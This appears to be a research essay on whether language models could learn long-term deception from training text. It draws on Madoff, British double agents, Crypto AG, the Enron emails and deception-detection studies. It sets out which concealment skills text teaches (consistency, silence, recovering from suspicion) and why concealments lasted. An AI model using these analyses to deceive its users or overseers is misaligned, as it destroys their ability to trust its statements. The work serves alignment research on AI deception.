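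The SEC could have recognized Madoff's fraud before it was exposed, so hindsight doesn't excuse its failure. The 2005 complaint explained in detail why his profits were impossible, and Kotz found that several private firms, which had no legal power to demand records, had decided not to invest because of the same warning signs. But later accounts exaggerate how obvious the fraud was to people who, as Kotz told Federal News Network, "just didn't fathom" that Madoff would run a Ponzi scheme.

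Such accounts also arrange events so that they lead to the collapse. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Failure* (2010), one senator describes Kotz's chronology as 15 years of missed opportunities, and another complains that staff never made the single phone call that would have settled the matter. Someone writing in 2007 could have described the same events as a series of successful inspections. Madoff also presented events as leading to the collapse when he told the court that he had realised his arrest would "inevitably come". These accounts all end in exposure because they could only be written after it, so readers who see only this kind of story may wrongly conclude that long deceptions are always exposed.

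### Confessions and their uses

A deceiver's confession usually has a practical purpose, so it may not supply the reasoning that other documents lack. Madoff read his statement in court from a prepared text, and his lawyer told the judge that it would cover all the legal elements of the 11 charges, according to the transcript in *United States of America v. Bernard L. Madoff* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2009). A statement written for that purpose does not need to explain how the fraud worked from day to day.

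Madoff also named no accomplices, and he stressed that his firm's other businesses, which his brother and sons managed, were honest and profitable. Evidence at the later trial showed that more than $750 million of clients' money had gone to support those businesses between 1997 and 2008. Joseph Cotchett, a lawyer for some of the victims, interviewed Madoff in prison and thought he was willing to talk because he wanted to clear his relatives, according to Cotchett, Pitre & McCarthy's *Cotchett Pitre McCarthy First Law Firm to Interview Bernie Madoff*.

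In his interview with Kotz, Madoff denied making false records for the SEC, apart from client statements, but in 2014 a jury convicted employees who had helped make many such records. After that interview, Madoff told a reporter that banks and hedge funds "had to know" about the fraud, according to Newsday. DiPascali confessed more directly, admitting that the trades were "all fake", but he also claimed he had long believed that Madoff had other assets to cover clients' claims, according to the Long Island Press.

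A confession to one deception can therefore itself be deceptive. A model trained only on Madoff's statement would learn that he began his fraud in the early 1990s and acted alone. Both claims are probably false, but the model would need the trial evidence to learn that, and this evidence may be far from the statement in the corpus.

### What a failed deception can teach

Despite these weaknesses, exposed frauds can probably teach a model more than how to fail, because an account of a failure often identifies the weak point. Madoff told Kotz that he had twice thought the fraud was over, both times because he expected the SEC to check his holdings with the central depository. He said that he had no false depository records ready, but the SEC alleged that DiPascali had prepared some. Such records might have fooled an examiner who asked Madoff for them, but not one who asked the depository. The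 deception therefore depended on nobody asking an outsider. Kotz accordingly proposed that SEC examiners always check a sample of trades with independent parties when someone alleges fraud. The same account can help a reader detect a fraud or plan one that is harder to detect.

A long fraud also includes many successful deceptions. Madoff got through five inquiries before the money ran out, and Kotz describes them in detail because his task was to explain why they failed. For those 16 years, the record describes successful concealment, with evidence from both Madoff and the people he deceived. This weakens the implication that one can learn almost nothing about successful concealment from a corpus of exposed deceptions.

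It is less clear how much skill those successes involved. Kotz blames inexperienced staff, narrow questions and letters that nobody sent. Madoff cooperated with examiners and testified without a lawyer to look as if he had nothing to hide, but this would not have saved him if an examiner had telephoned the depository. A model that imitated him would copy methods that worked against unusually weak checks.

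Collections of cases are better for separating skill from luck, because readers can compare frauds that failed early with frauds that failed late. In ACFE's data, the median fraud lasted 11 months at organisations with a formal system for reporting suspicions and 17 months at those without one. The two groups probably differ in other ways too, so the reporting system may not explain the whole gap.

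## Concealments that succeeded and were disclosed later

Some long deceptions succeed and end quietly but are still recorded in detail, because the people who ran them later describe them or leave papers for others to publish. In the cases below, readers waited between one year and several decades for these accounts.

| Concealment | When it ran | Main account | Years from end to account |
|---|---|---|---|
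| Britain's control of German spies | 1940–45 | Official report of 1945, published in 1972 | 27 |
| Ultra, Britain's reading of enemy codes | Second World War | Memoir by an officer who distributed the results, 1974 | 29 |
| A British agent's false Nazi network | 1942 to at least 1947 | Security service files, opened in 2014 | Up to 67 |
| CIA ownership of the Swiss firm Crypto AG | 1970–2018 | Internal histories that reporters obtained, 2020 | 2 |
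| An FBI agent in the New York Mafia | 1976–81 | The agent's memoir, 1988 | 7 |
| The novelist E. M. Forster's homosexuality | Until his death in 1970 | A novel in 1971 and private diaries in 2011 | 1 and 41 |

### Britain's double agents

The fullest of these accounts is Masterman's *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945* (1972). Masterman, an Oxford historian, helped to run double agents, spies Germany sent to Britain who secretly worked for the British. He claimed that Britain "actively ran and controlled the German espionage system in this country" between 1940 and 1944. He wrote the report in the summer of 1945, when he had all the relevant files, and published it 27 years later with few cuts. The text is now free to read online, so a web crawler could collect it.

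According to Masterman, an agent spent months or years sending mostly true information, because the Germans would believe an important lie only from a source they already trusted. From January 1941, a committee met weekly to decide which facts Britain could safely give away. If the Germans asked for a report on factories in Wolverhampton, the agent or someone in his place went there, so that the report contained what a real spy would have noticed. Case officers also kept track of when their agents should complain about money.

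This was a patient concealment, in which the deceivers told small truths to prepare for a large lie. Their own account describes the daily work of maintaining a deception, which fiction mostly leaves out. One parachutist could need a case officer, a wireless operator, two guards and a housekeeper. The files on one agent, Garbo, filled more than fifty volumes. Masterman thought that only careful records could stop an agent from contradicting something he had said six months earlier.

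Masterman's report is a less reliable guide to which precautions mattered. For much of the war the British assumed that Germany had other spies who could contradict the agents Britain controlled, and they later concluded that they had been too cautious. They once ran an agent badly on purpose, so that the Germans would see through him and trust the others more, but the Germans went on believing him. German spymasters defended their agents against doubts because their own prestige depended on them. Masterman warned that such luck was unlikely to recur, so a reader who copied the British methods against a more alert enemy might do much worse.

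Masterman also concealed in the book how Britain knew that Berlin believed the agents' reports. His opening chapter attributes this knowledge to "secret sources". *A Pioneering Experiment* (2014), an article in a CIA journal, explains that Britain had broken Enigma, the German cipher.

The publication of Masterman's account of the Double Cross System depended on his persistence. His early proposals to publish were turned down, and The Bookbag's *The Double Cross System by J C Masterman* reports that he had kept an illicit copy. He wanted to restore confidence in the secret services after the spy scandals of the 1950s and 1960s, and complained that their "successes are never mentioned". An organisation that wants credit has more reason to disclose successes it is proud of than ones it is ashamed of.

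### Ultra and its ten thousand insiders

About 10,000 people worked at Bletchley Park, the centre of British codebreaking, producing intelligence known as Ultra. The first popular account in Britain was *The Ultra Secret*, published in 1974 by F. W. Winterbotham, who had supervised the distribution of the intelligence.

The silence about Ultra is a useful check on the leak rates that Grimes estimated from exposed conspiracies. At his lowest rate, about four leaks per million people per year, a secret shared by 10,000 people would have about a two in three chance of coming out within 29 years. Ultra therefore stayed secret somewhat longer than his formula predicts, but not long enough to refute it, and a single case chosen because it lasted could not refute it anyway.

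Individual codebreakers left very different amounts of testimony. Mair Russell-Jones, who worked on Enigma messages, did not talk about it until 1998. The memoir she then wrote with her son appeared in 2014, about seventy years after the events. Jean Briggs Watters, who also worked on the Enigma effort, died in 2018 without revealing the details of her work. For most of those years, keeping the secret required little more than changing the subject, so even a perfect memoir would contain few examples of skilful lying.

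### Crypto AG

Crypto AG sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. From 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly owned the company and had many of its machines rigged so that the two agencies could read customers' messages. The CIA bought out the BND in the 1990s and sold the company's assets in 2018.

Miller (2020), *The intelligence coup of the century*, revealed the company's ownership in *The Washington Post*. The Daily Herald's reprint, *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*, describes his two main sources, a 96-page CIA history from 2004 and a German oral history from 2008. Neither government had declassified them. Official releases had disclosed much less. In 2014 the US National Security Agency (NSA) published some papers of William Friedman, the codebreaker who had first approached the company's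 founder. Heavy redactions left the terms of the two men's agreement unclear, according to Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*.

The histories preserve some of the deceivers' rules. A rigged algorithm had to pass the usual statistical tests, and if a customer found a flaw, it had to look like a mistake by a programmer or user. They also record several occasions when the secret nearly came out:

- **1977.** The chief executive dismissed an engineer, Peter Frutiger, who had apparently fixed the weaknesses in Syria's machines. The CIA was furious, because it would have preferred to keep him quiet on the payroll.
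- **1978.** The firm hired Mengia Caflisch, an engineer whom NSA officials considered "too bright to remain unwitting". She later designed an algorithm so strong that the NSA feared it could not read it. Fifty machines contained it before managers noticed, and they sold those to banks.
- **1982.** Argentina suspected that its machines had helped Britain in the Falklands War. A mathematician working secretly for the CIA flew to Buenos Aires and blamed an outdated device for scrambling speech. Argentina kept buying.
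- **1992.** Iran arrested a salesman, Hans Buehler, and held him for nine months. He could not give the secret away because nobody had told him.

These episodes show how the owners dealt with suspicion, but the accounts come from CIA historians describing their own agency's success. GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees intelligence, confirmed that the CIA history was authentic but found provable errors in its details about Switzerland. The recollections in the history also need careful reading. The mathematician told CIA historians that his "world fell apart completely" when he learned who owned the company, yet he agreed to join the operation before leaving the room.

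Even less text is available to a model. The source of the documents allowed journalists to publish only excerpts, and the CIA history largely stops when the Germans left, so it covers little of the last 25 years of CIA ownership. The Black Vault's archive page *Crypto AG* lists a CIA reply that neither confirms nor denies that relevant documents exist.

How well the secret was kept is also debatable. According to GPDel, a former head of research told the Swiss police in 1977 that American and German intelligence owned the company and were weakening its machines. Army specialists examined a machine and concluded in 1983 that they could neither prove nor rule out tampering. In 1994 the police questioned Buehler and 20 others, but only two could describe any alleged manipulation. A newspaper published parts of the story in 1995, and Schneier wrote in *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA* (2020) that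 the rigging had long been known and only the documents were new. The concealment succeeded mainly because enough customers did not act on the rumours. At least half a dozen countries cancelled or suspended contracts after Buehler's arrest became public, but Iran itself soon resumed buying.

### Undercover officers

Undercover police can often tell their stories sooner, because the operation is meant to end in a trial. Joseph Pistone of the FBI spent almost six years among members of the New York Mafia, posing as a jewel thief named Donnie Brasco. The FBI withdrew him in 1981, before any of them found him out, and he published *Donnie Brasco* in 1988. The book covers his preparation, his daily life undercover and the times he came under suspicion. Because he also testified in court, readers can check parts of it against other evidence.

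Unlike Pistone's targets, those of Eric Roberts never learned who he was. Roberts, a former bank clerk, worked for MI5, the British security service, and posed as a Gestapo officer to attract British people who wanted to help Germany. He gathered information on more than 500 suspects, who believed they were helping the Nazis while MI5 made sure they did no harm. The public learned of the operation only when the National Archives released the files in 2014. The files are valuable because officials wrote them during the operation, without knowing how it would end.

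A memoir is usually a weaker source than such files. In the foreword to Masterman's book, Norman Holmes Pearson, who had worked in wartime counterespionage, recommended the 1954 memoir of the double agent Eddie Chapman with less confidence than the other accounts. Some early memoirs also disclose one operation but keep the rest secret. Ewen Montagu described in 1953 how Britain had used a corpse carrying false letters to mislead Germany about the invasion of Sicily, but Masterman's account of the double agents did not appear until 19 years later.

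### Identities hidden for decades

People also conceal things about themselves that others would punish or despise. In *Stigma* (1963), the sociologist Erving Goffman called such people "discreditable", meaning that others would think less of them if they knew. Their main task is to control information, which includes deciding whom to tell and keeping the people who know apart from those who don't. Goffman drew heavily on autobiographies, and therefore on people who had eventually decided to write about themselves.

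E. M. Forster wrote *Maurice*, a novel about love between men, in 1913 and 1914, when sex between men was a crime in England. He showed it to friends but kept it from the public. Parliament partly lifted the ban in 1967, Forster died in 1970, and the novel appeared in 1971. He also kept a locked diary from 1909 to 1967, which scholars published in 2011. It records what he thought while he was still hiding his sexuality from the public, and does so better than a late memoir or an official history can.

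The literary critic Anatole Broyard came from a Black Creole family in New Orleans and lived as a white man in New York and Connecticut. His children learned of his background only shortly before he died in 1990. His daughter, Bliss Broyard, traced relatives she had never met and published *One Drop* in 2007. She could establish what he had hidden, but she had to infer much of his reasoning from other people's memories.

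### Secrets that nobody else has heard

Most people who keep secrets are not famous enough for anyone to investigate after their death. Slepian (2024) defines secrecy as the intention to keep information from someone, so a person who has an affair and decides to hide it has a secret at once, even if the subject never comes up. He found that people think about their secrets on their own far more often than they have to hide them in conversation. Some of these secrets would not count as deception under the definition used here, because they leave nobody with a false belief.

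Slepian found that 97% of people in his studies were keeping at least one secret. The average person had 13, including five they had told nobody. The average depends on what researchers count, and IFLScience's *The average person holds nine moderately significant secrets* reports a lower figure from a study by Melbourne psychologists.

If other people know eight of the 13 secrets, they could one day write about them. The University of Melbourne reports that people also keep almost 17 secrets for others. The remaining five of the 13 can reach the record only through the secret-keeper or papers they leave behind. Columbia News' *Keeping Secrets* describes a survey of 1,000 people who had not revealed those five before they answered Slepian's questionnaire, which sorted secrets into 38 categories. Their answers recorded thousands of successful concealments, but only as totals, so a figure for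 infidelity does not include the cover story.

Anonymous confessions contain more detail. Since 2005 the website PostSecret has published secrets that strangers mail in on postcards. A card usually has room for a sentence or two, and the site displays the cards as pictures, so a corpus of text would miss many of them. Posts on confession forums such as those on Reddit can be much longer, but the writer rarely returns ten years later to report whether the secret stayed hidden.

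### Why these concealments lasted

Institutions gave several of these deceivers help that a private person would not have. Lawyers in Liechtenstein hid Crypto AG's owners behind shares that carried no names, and the BND secretly paid Iran $1 million for Buehler's release. The same institutions also kept incriminating records that an embezzler would burn. When the company's founder fell ill, a CIA officer posing as a historian went through his office, removed the incriminating papers and sent them to CIA headquarters, where they remained, hidden from the public but preserved.

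The deceived parties often made themselves easier to deceive. German spymasters wanted their agents to be genuine, and many governments kept using Crypto machines because replacing them was a nuisance. Nigeria had left a large shipment of the machines in its original packaging for two years. These deceptions succeeded against people who were not checking very hard, much as Madoff's did against the SEC.

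Finally, many of the participants mostly had to keep quiet rather than make things up. The Bletchley staff had to say nothing, and most of Crypto's salesmen could truthfully say they believed in their product. The main exceptions are double agents and undercover officers, who had to invent false stories and remember them for years. Their accounts are therefore the richest source here for a model learning to maintain a lie, but there are relatively few of them.

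### How far the claim must be narrowed

The earlier model of selection left out voluntary disclosure, but it is easy to add. Let r be the chance that a concealment which ended quietly becomes public later. With a discovery rate of d and a quiet-ending rate of q, as before:

share of concealments that reach the record = (d + r × q) / (d + q)

Suppose that r is 5%, which is only a guess. For the skilled concealers in the earlier example, with d = 0.03 and q = 0.1, one in seven recorded cases would be a success that somebody disclosed later. For concealers who are almost never caught, with d = 0.001, the proportion would be five in six. Memoirs and archives therefore matter most for concealments that are almost never discovered.

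r varies widely. It is probably high for a wartime triumph whose participants are proud of it, and close to zero for a thief who kept the money and was never caught. The claim that long, successful concealment leaves no record should therefore be weakened to say that it usually leaves no public record while it is under way, and that what appears later is selective and often written from memory. These later accounts include some of the most detailed records of deception that exist, but they come mostly from governments and from people who were no longer afraid.

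Chance also affects which records survive. GPDel considered it lucky that Swiss intelligence had kept its files on Crypto AG, which officials found in a converted wartime bunker. Between 2011 and 2014 the same service had destroyed other papers from its dealings with foreign agencies, and the committee could not establish everything that was lost.

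## Deceptive text that nothing marks as deceptive

When nobody discovers or discloses a deception, its false statements may still end up in a corpus, where they look like ordinary pages. A corpus can therefore contain a lot of successful deception but very little information about it. For example, a model's training data may include the full text of a hotel owner's fake review, but the page does not show who wrote it, why the hotel needed the bookings, or how many readers booked a room because of it.

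### How much there may be

The best estimate of undetected deception concerns company statements. According to Dyck and colleagues, about 10% of large listed US companies commit securities fraud in an average year, and only a third of these frauds come to light. So nearly 7% of these companies mislead investors in ways that no court or newspaper ever corrects. Most of what these companies publish is probably still true, because a company that hides a loss has no reason to lie about its factories and staff.

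Researchers who study such statements have to start from frauds that have been discovered. *Linguistic Correlates of Deception* (2017) compares 102 narratives from the annual reports of companies caught in fraud with 306 from similar companies. The comparison group is larger because honest reports outnumber deceptive ones, but the ratio is not an estimate of how common fraud is. If Dyck and colleagues' rate applied to the comparison group, about 20 of the 306 supposedly honest reports would come from companies with undetected fraud.

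Fake reviews and fabricated research papers are harder to count because, as with cartels, we only know about the ones somebody caught. We can still estimate how much text they might account for. Academic PDFs make up 13.6% of the Olmo 3 mix, or about 800 billion tokens. Paper mills sell fabricated papers to researchers who need publications, and if 1% of the PDFs came from them, that would be about 8 billion tokens of unmarked deceptive text. User reviews made up 1.2% of web pages after the DCLM-fasttext filter. If their share of the web pages in the mix is the same, and one in ten is fake (a figure chosen only for illustration), the fake reviews would come to about 5 billion tokens.

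Deceptive text can remain unmarked even after the deception is exposed. When a journal retracts a fabricated paper, the notice may be on a separate page, and copies on other sites may carry no warning. A model may then read the paper and the notice in different context windows, or read only the paper.

### The Enron emails

The Enron archive is a rare example of text written inside a company while it was committing fraud. According to *The Enron Corpus* (Noever, 2020), the energy trading company chose its own revenue figures and hid its losses in shell companies until it went bankrupt in December 2001. More than 20 executives later pleaded guilty or were convicted. In 2003 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission released about 1.6 million of the company's emails while investigating its part in California's electricity crisis.

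The commission had posted the emails in an unusable format. According to MIT Technology Review's *The Immortal Life of the Enron E-mails*, the MIT researcher Leslie Kaelbling bought the raw files from a government contractor for $10,000, and others removed duplicates and private messages. *A Sensitivity-Aware Test Collection for Search Among Personal Information* (2026) explains that later versions leave out more because employees could ask to have documents removed.

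About half a million messages went into the Pile, an open corpus from 2020. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) gives their share of the corpus as 0.14%. The emails come to about 280 million tokens at the corpus's average of 0.29 tokens per byte, and training a model once on the whole Pile trains it on each email twice. Gao and colleagues included the emails because the rest of the corpus contained hardly any email, and did not list the fraud among their reasons.

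### How few messages concern the fraud

A contest for software that finds evidence for lawsuits produced the most useful count. Hedin, Tomlinson and colleagues, in *Overview of the TREC 2009 Legal Track*, describe how the organisers wrote a mock complaint accusing Enron of securities fraud. Eleven teams then searched 569,034 messages, from the mailboxes of about 150 employees, for documents the complaint demanded. Reviewers, many of them law students, checked a sample of 2,700 to 4,000 messages for each subject, and a lawyer in charge of the subject ruled on any judgement that a team disputed. The samples gave these estimates:

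| Subject | Messages | Share of all messages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| "Prepay" deals | 1,524 | 0.3 |
| Deals that Enron said complied with the accounting rule FAS 140 | 3,801 | 0.7 |
| Whether Enron would meet its financial forecasts | 1,685 | 0.3 |
| Destroying or keeping documents | 3,163 | 0.6 |
| Energy schedules and bids | 26,839 | 4.7 |
| Football, including betting and fantasy leagues | 8,454 | 1.5 |

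In a prepay deal, a buyer pays in advance for a commodity such as gas. FAS 140 covers when a company may treat assets as sold. Both affected how much debt appeared in Enron's accounts. The first three subjects together account for at most about 7,000 messages, or 1.2% of the collection, and employees wrote more than that about football.

A message can be relevant to the complaint without being deceptive. A note about a prepay deal may be entirely accurate, and a message about keeping documents may only repeat a routine policy. The number of messages in which the sender deliberately misled the recipient about the company's finances is unknown and could be far below 7,000. The count could also miss some deception, since a liar may avoid the subject.

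The reviewers' difficulties suggest that the relevant messages were not obvious. For five of the contest's seven subjects, the documents that both a team and the reviewers marked as relevant never made up more than half of those that either had marked. For football, this overlap was above 70% in three of the four sets of results. People agreed much more easily on whether a message was about football than on whether it was about a prepay deal.

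### What a reader could infer without the court record

Suppose an Enron employee emails a colleague to confirm the date and amount of a prepay deal before the end of the quarter. A reader can infer that there was a deal and that somebody was in a hurry. To recognise a deception, the reader would also need to know how Enron reported the money and what investors believed as a result. The email doesn't include that information, and the employee may not have known it. Noever notes that investigators took no legal action against 99.83% of the people with Enron email addresses, so many messages about misleading deals probably came from people who were being honest.

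The senior executives knew more but wrote little. Noever found few revealing emails from Kenneth Lay and Jeffrey Skilling, the company's two best-known leaders, and suggests they may have been reluctant to put their views in writing. Across the archive, words associated with trust and anticipation were much more common than words associated with fear or anger. When one employee complained in May 2000 that "This job is absolutely crazy", she meant that she was busy.

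Noever's attempts to find suspects and evidence automatically depended on information from outside the emails. To identify the people investigators cared about, Noever added the salaries and bonuses of 145 executives, because the emails left too many gaps. To find evidence about the California electricity case, Noever used 855 messages that legal experts had already labeled, 139 as relevant and 716 as irrelevant. The best program reached 99% accuracy, but answering "irrelevant" every time would have scored 84% on the full set. The program had learned which words go with the subject of the lawsuit, which is much easier than working out who was lying.

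Murtuza (2025), in *Scout*, gave a language model Enron emails and background on the investigation. The model summarised the emails and pointed out details such as meetings and purchases. Murtuza reports no accuracy figures, so how much evidence the model missed is unknown. But the demonstration does show how ordinary such messages can look, even to a reader told about the fraud.

### Did models learn deceit from Enron?

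The hypothesis that language models learned deceit from these emails looks weak because the emails contain so little text. If the messages on prepay deals, FAS 140 and forecasts are of average length, they contain about 3.4 million tokens, or less than 0.002% of the Pile. By comparison, the posts in the Mafiascum collection, from one forum for a game about lying, contain about 45 million tokens.

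Even a small share of deceptive text may affect a model. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) cites research in which the number of planted documents needed to corrupt a model stayed nearly constant as models grew. But attackers design planted documents to repeat one consistent pattern, whereas the Enron messages come from many people with different jobs, most of whom were not trying to deceive anyone.

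A direct test would be to train one model on a corpus that includes the Enron emails and another on the same corpus with an equal amount of honest business email in their place, then compare how often and how well they deceive. A third model, trained on the first corpus with only the fraud-related messages removed, would show whether those messages mattered. No such comparison seems to have been published. *The Secret Agenda* tests strategic lying in finished models, so its experiments cannot trace a lie to any part of the training data. The Olmo 3 mix has no dedicated collection of Enron emails, so deception by a model trained on it would be evidence that a model can learn to deceive without one.

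### Lying separated from factual error

If deceptive writing had a recognisable style, a model could learn to distinguish lies from honest statements without any court record. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* tests for such a style in short persuasive texts in German and English, labelled by whether the writers believed their arguments, not by whether the arguments were correct.

The researchers collected three sets of texts:

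- **First German set (1,031 texts).** Participants argued for a statement they were given and reported afterwards whether they believed it. Arguing for something can change a person's mind, so some of these reports may not match what the writer believed at the start.
- **Second German set (968 texts).** Participants chose the statement they believed most strongly from a list of ten, confirmed their choice and gave their reasons. Each then wrote one argument for the statement and one for its opposite, in random order.
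- **English set (804 texts).** Participants in the United Kingdom followed the same procedure as in the second German set.

To raise the stakes, the researchers promised a bonus for convincing arguments and, in the later sets, told participants that their texts would appear in a public forum.

None of the word patterns that psychologists associate with lying, such as fewer uses of "I" or less detail about time and place, had a statistically significant correlation with deception in any of the three sets. Four older English datasets showed some significant correlations, but they were weak and inconsistent. For example, one measure of authentic-sounding language correlated with honesty in opinion essays but with deception in personal stories.

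Automatic detectors did no better. On one of the older sets of opinion essays, a language model the researchers trained for the task reached an F1 score of nearly 0.8, where random guessing gives about 0.5. On the new texts, detectors of every type scored close to chance. The best results from general-purpose language models with varied instructions were between 0.53 and 0.57, apart from one score of 0.73 from a model that labeled every text deceptive. Larger models were not much better.

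The models' explanations show that they often erred by treating plausible or confident text as sincere. One participant correctly explained that camels store fat in their humps, but did not believe it. A model judged the writer honest because the information was accurate. Another participant argued, against their own belief, that the humps store water, and the model accepted that too.

The results may not apply to all deception. German and English are closely related, the texts averaged fewer than 100 tokens, and the writers risked nothing by lying. Honest and dishonest writers were also both trying to persuade, and probably used the same techniques. A long series of statements by someone with a lot to lose might contain more clues. Even so, the detectors trained for this task learned from labelled examples, which a model in pretraining doesn't have.

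### What prediction can extract from an unmarked lie

A model can learn from a lie without recognising it. To predict the text of a fake hotel review, it must learn what makes a review sound genuine, such as a small complaint about the parking or a mention of a daughter's birthday. But it can learn the same thing from honest reviews, because those are what the liar is copying. The better a fake imitates honest text, the less a model can learn from it beyond what it would learn from honest text anyway. Unmarked lies may therefore add little to a model's skill at deceiving, despite their volume.

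A model may also learn the truth behind a lie, if other documents contradict it. Krestnikov studied a simple version of this by training small language models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems. In the main tests, each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov measured the models' preference with this ratio, where P is the probability that a model gives to an answer and the sum covers every error that could have occurred:

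share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + Σ P(falseᵢ)]

A model that only copied the frequencies in its training data would score 50%. Comparing the correct answer with a single wrong one would be misleading, because if a model gave 50% probability to the correct answer and 5% to each of ten possible errors, the correct answer would be more probable in every comparison even though the model had no preference for the truth.

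When the errors were random, the largest model in the main experiment favoured the correct answers, with a share of 59%, while smaller models showed no preference. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, no model in that experiment favoured the correct answers, whose share ranged from 43.5% to 48.8%. The correct answers did slightly better against a different false rule, which corrupted only the first step of a calculation, and were narrowly preferred. Krestnikov had expected models to favour the truth because random errors are harder to store, but two experiments designed to confirm this explanation did not.

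If the pattern holds for ordinary text, a model can more easily detect the lies of someone who tells everyone a different story than the lies of someone who keeps to one story. Madoff's staff worked to keep their false records consistent, so training might not have filtered out their version of events. But the evidence comes from small models and artificial problems, and real documents differ in much more than their consistency.

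The number of documents supporting the true and false versions also matters. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes earlier research in which models represented a simple form of "truth", namely agreement with most of the training examples. *Fortune* named Enron "America's most innovative company" for six years in a row. A corpus collected in 2000 would have contained mostly praise for the company, while one collected today contains a huge amount of text about its fraud. If nobody has exposed a lie, most documents on the subject may still repeat it.

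More training does not reliably solve this. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports a test in which models received examples of obviously true or false claims, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan", and then judged surprising truths and common misconceptions. During pretraining, the models switched back and forth between judging claims by whether they were true and by whether they merely sounded true.

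### Facts scattered across documents

Sometimes it takes several documents together to contradict a lie. Treutlein and colleagues showed in 2024 that language models can infer a hidden value from indirect evidence spread across their training data. In principle, a model could identify an unnamed city after reading only its distances to several known ones.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) extends this line of research to inferences that use facts from earlier training to explain examples the model sees later. It also describes experiments in which models were trained on statements from reliable and unreliable sources, then on further text that agreed with the reliable ones and contradicted the rest. The models learned more of what the reliable sources had stated. A model might similarly learn to discount a company whose forecasts keep turning out wrong, provided the results are in the corpus.

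Some real frauds left enough evidence for this kind of reasoning, as the 2005 complaint about Madoff shows. A model trained on documents from that time might have reached the same conclusion, but that would be much harder than inferring a single hidden value, because most of the relevant documents repeated the lie. A model has even less evidence of a well-kept secret, since the deceiver tries to keep anything contradictory out of the public record.

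Evidence that a statement is false also doesn't show that it is a lie. A model that compares Enron's accounts with later corrections can learn that the profits were wrong, but it cannot tell deception from an honest mistake without evidence of whether the person who wrote the figures knew they were wrong.

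## Which deceptive skills imitation could supply

Deceiving someone for a long time takes several skills, and human text contains far more material on some than on others. A model could learn from novels and forum posts how to make up an excuse but learn little about how to maintain it for a year.

### Seven skills and the text about them

The table divides deception into seven skills. Nobody has counted the examples of each, so the entries are judgements based on what the genres contain.

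| Skill | Examples in text | Is the reasoning shown? | Is the outcome shown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing a plausible falsehood | Very many, in every genre | Often in fiction, seldom elsewhere | Often in fiction and games, never in unmarked deceptive text |
| Modelling what the listener believes | Many, mostly in fiction | Often in fiction | Usually, through the listener's reply |
| Choosing when to lie | Many decisions to lie, few decisions not to | In fiction and anonymous confessions | Only for lies that people told |
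| Keeping a story consistent | Some, in forum games, trial evidence and wartime records | Rarely | Mostly when it fails |
| Staying silent | Very few | In some diaries and memoirs | Rarely |
| Recovering from suspicion | Some, in fiction, official inquiries and spy histories | Sometimes | Usually |
| Sustaining all of this for months | Few | In a handful of detailed accounts | Usually as exposure or late disclosure |

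Deceiving by omission is hard to learn from text because a model is trained to predict words that somebody wrote. When a bookkeeper leaves a payment out of a list, the text continues with the next item. The model learns the same thing from that item as it would from an honest list, unless a narrator or investigator points out the gap.

Text also gives an incomplete record of how people choose when to lie. Someone who considers a lie, decides it is too risky and tells the truth leaves only an honest sentence behind. The corpus therefore contains many lies but few records of people deciding against one, so a model that imitates it may learn to lie more boldly than a careful person would.

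Human text covers recovering from suspicion better than keeping a story consistent, because people like to write about narrow escapes. The accounts of Crypto AG and Madoff contain much less about the quiet years between escapes, when consistency was the main task.

### What a learner cannot see in text

Imitation may be limited in the deceptive skills it can teach because deceivers do not write down all their thoughts. A letter that a swindler planned for weeks may look the same as one improvised in ten minutes. A model can therefore learn to write similar letters without learning to plan, and the difference will matter when it faces a situation unlike any in the corpus. Novels do describe deceivers' planning, but it is invented by the novelist.

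Text also gives a model no reaction to its own lies, only accounts of how people reacted to other people's. A child who tells a bad lie sees a parent's face change and tries something else next time. In pretraining, if a model would have produced a worse excuse than the human writer did, no character in the text doubts the model's version, so the model doesn't learn that it would fail.

### How small slips add up

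Errors also accumulate. Suppose that each statement in a cover story has a 1% chance of containing a slip that gives the story away. The probability that the story is still intact after n statements is:

0.99ⁿ

That is 90% after 10 statements, 37% after 100 and only 0.7% after 500.

The formula assumes that the chance of a slip never changes, that each slip is independent of the others, and that the deceiver never repairs one. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, make the same assumptions about long tasks in general and turn the formula round. If p is the probability of getting one step right, the number of steps at which the chance of complete success falls to s is:

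n = ln(s) / ln(p)

The chance of success falls to one half after 69 steps when p is 99%, and after 693 steps when p is 99.9%. Making a tenth as many slips therefore lets a story last about ten times as long. To have a 90% chance of getting through 500 statements without a slip, a deceiver could slip, on average, only about once in 4,700 statements.

The result also depends heavily on the assumptions. If the deceiver explains away nine slips out of ten, the chance of surviving 500 statements rises from 0.7% to 61%. Slips also don't expose a deceiver when nobody follows them up, as the Securities and Exchange Commission repeatedly failed to do with Madoff. Deceivers also differ in how often they slip. If half never slip and the other half slip in 2% of their statements, the average is still 1%, but half of all the stories survive.

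Slips can also make further slips more likely, so errors can build up faster than the formula suggests. Sinha and colleagues gave language models a list of words with a number for each, then asked them to keep a running total as the words came up one at a time. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best of them made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of the runs.

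The researchers then altered the record of each model's earlier answers. The more wrong answers they put in, the more mistakes the model made later. Larger models had the same problem. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to continue text tends to follow a history full of errors with more errors. Models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not show this effect.

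The same tendency could affect a base model that plays a liar, although lying is a different task from adding numbers. After the model has written one clumsy excuse, the most probable continuation may be the rest of a clumsy liar's story.

### How an imitator drifts away from its examples

In the theory of imitation learning, a program learns a task by copying an expert's recorded actions. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that its errors can grow with the square of the length of the task. Suppose that the program makes a mistake with probability ε in the situations that the expert met, and that the task has T steps. If each step can cost at most 1, then:

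cost of the learner ≤ cost of the expert + T²ε

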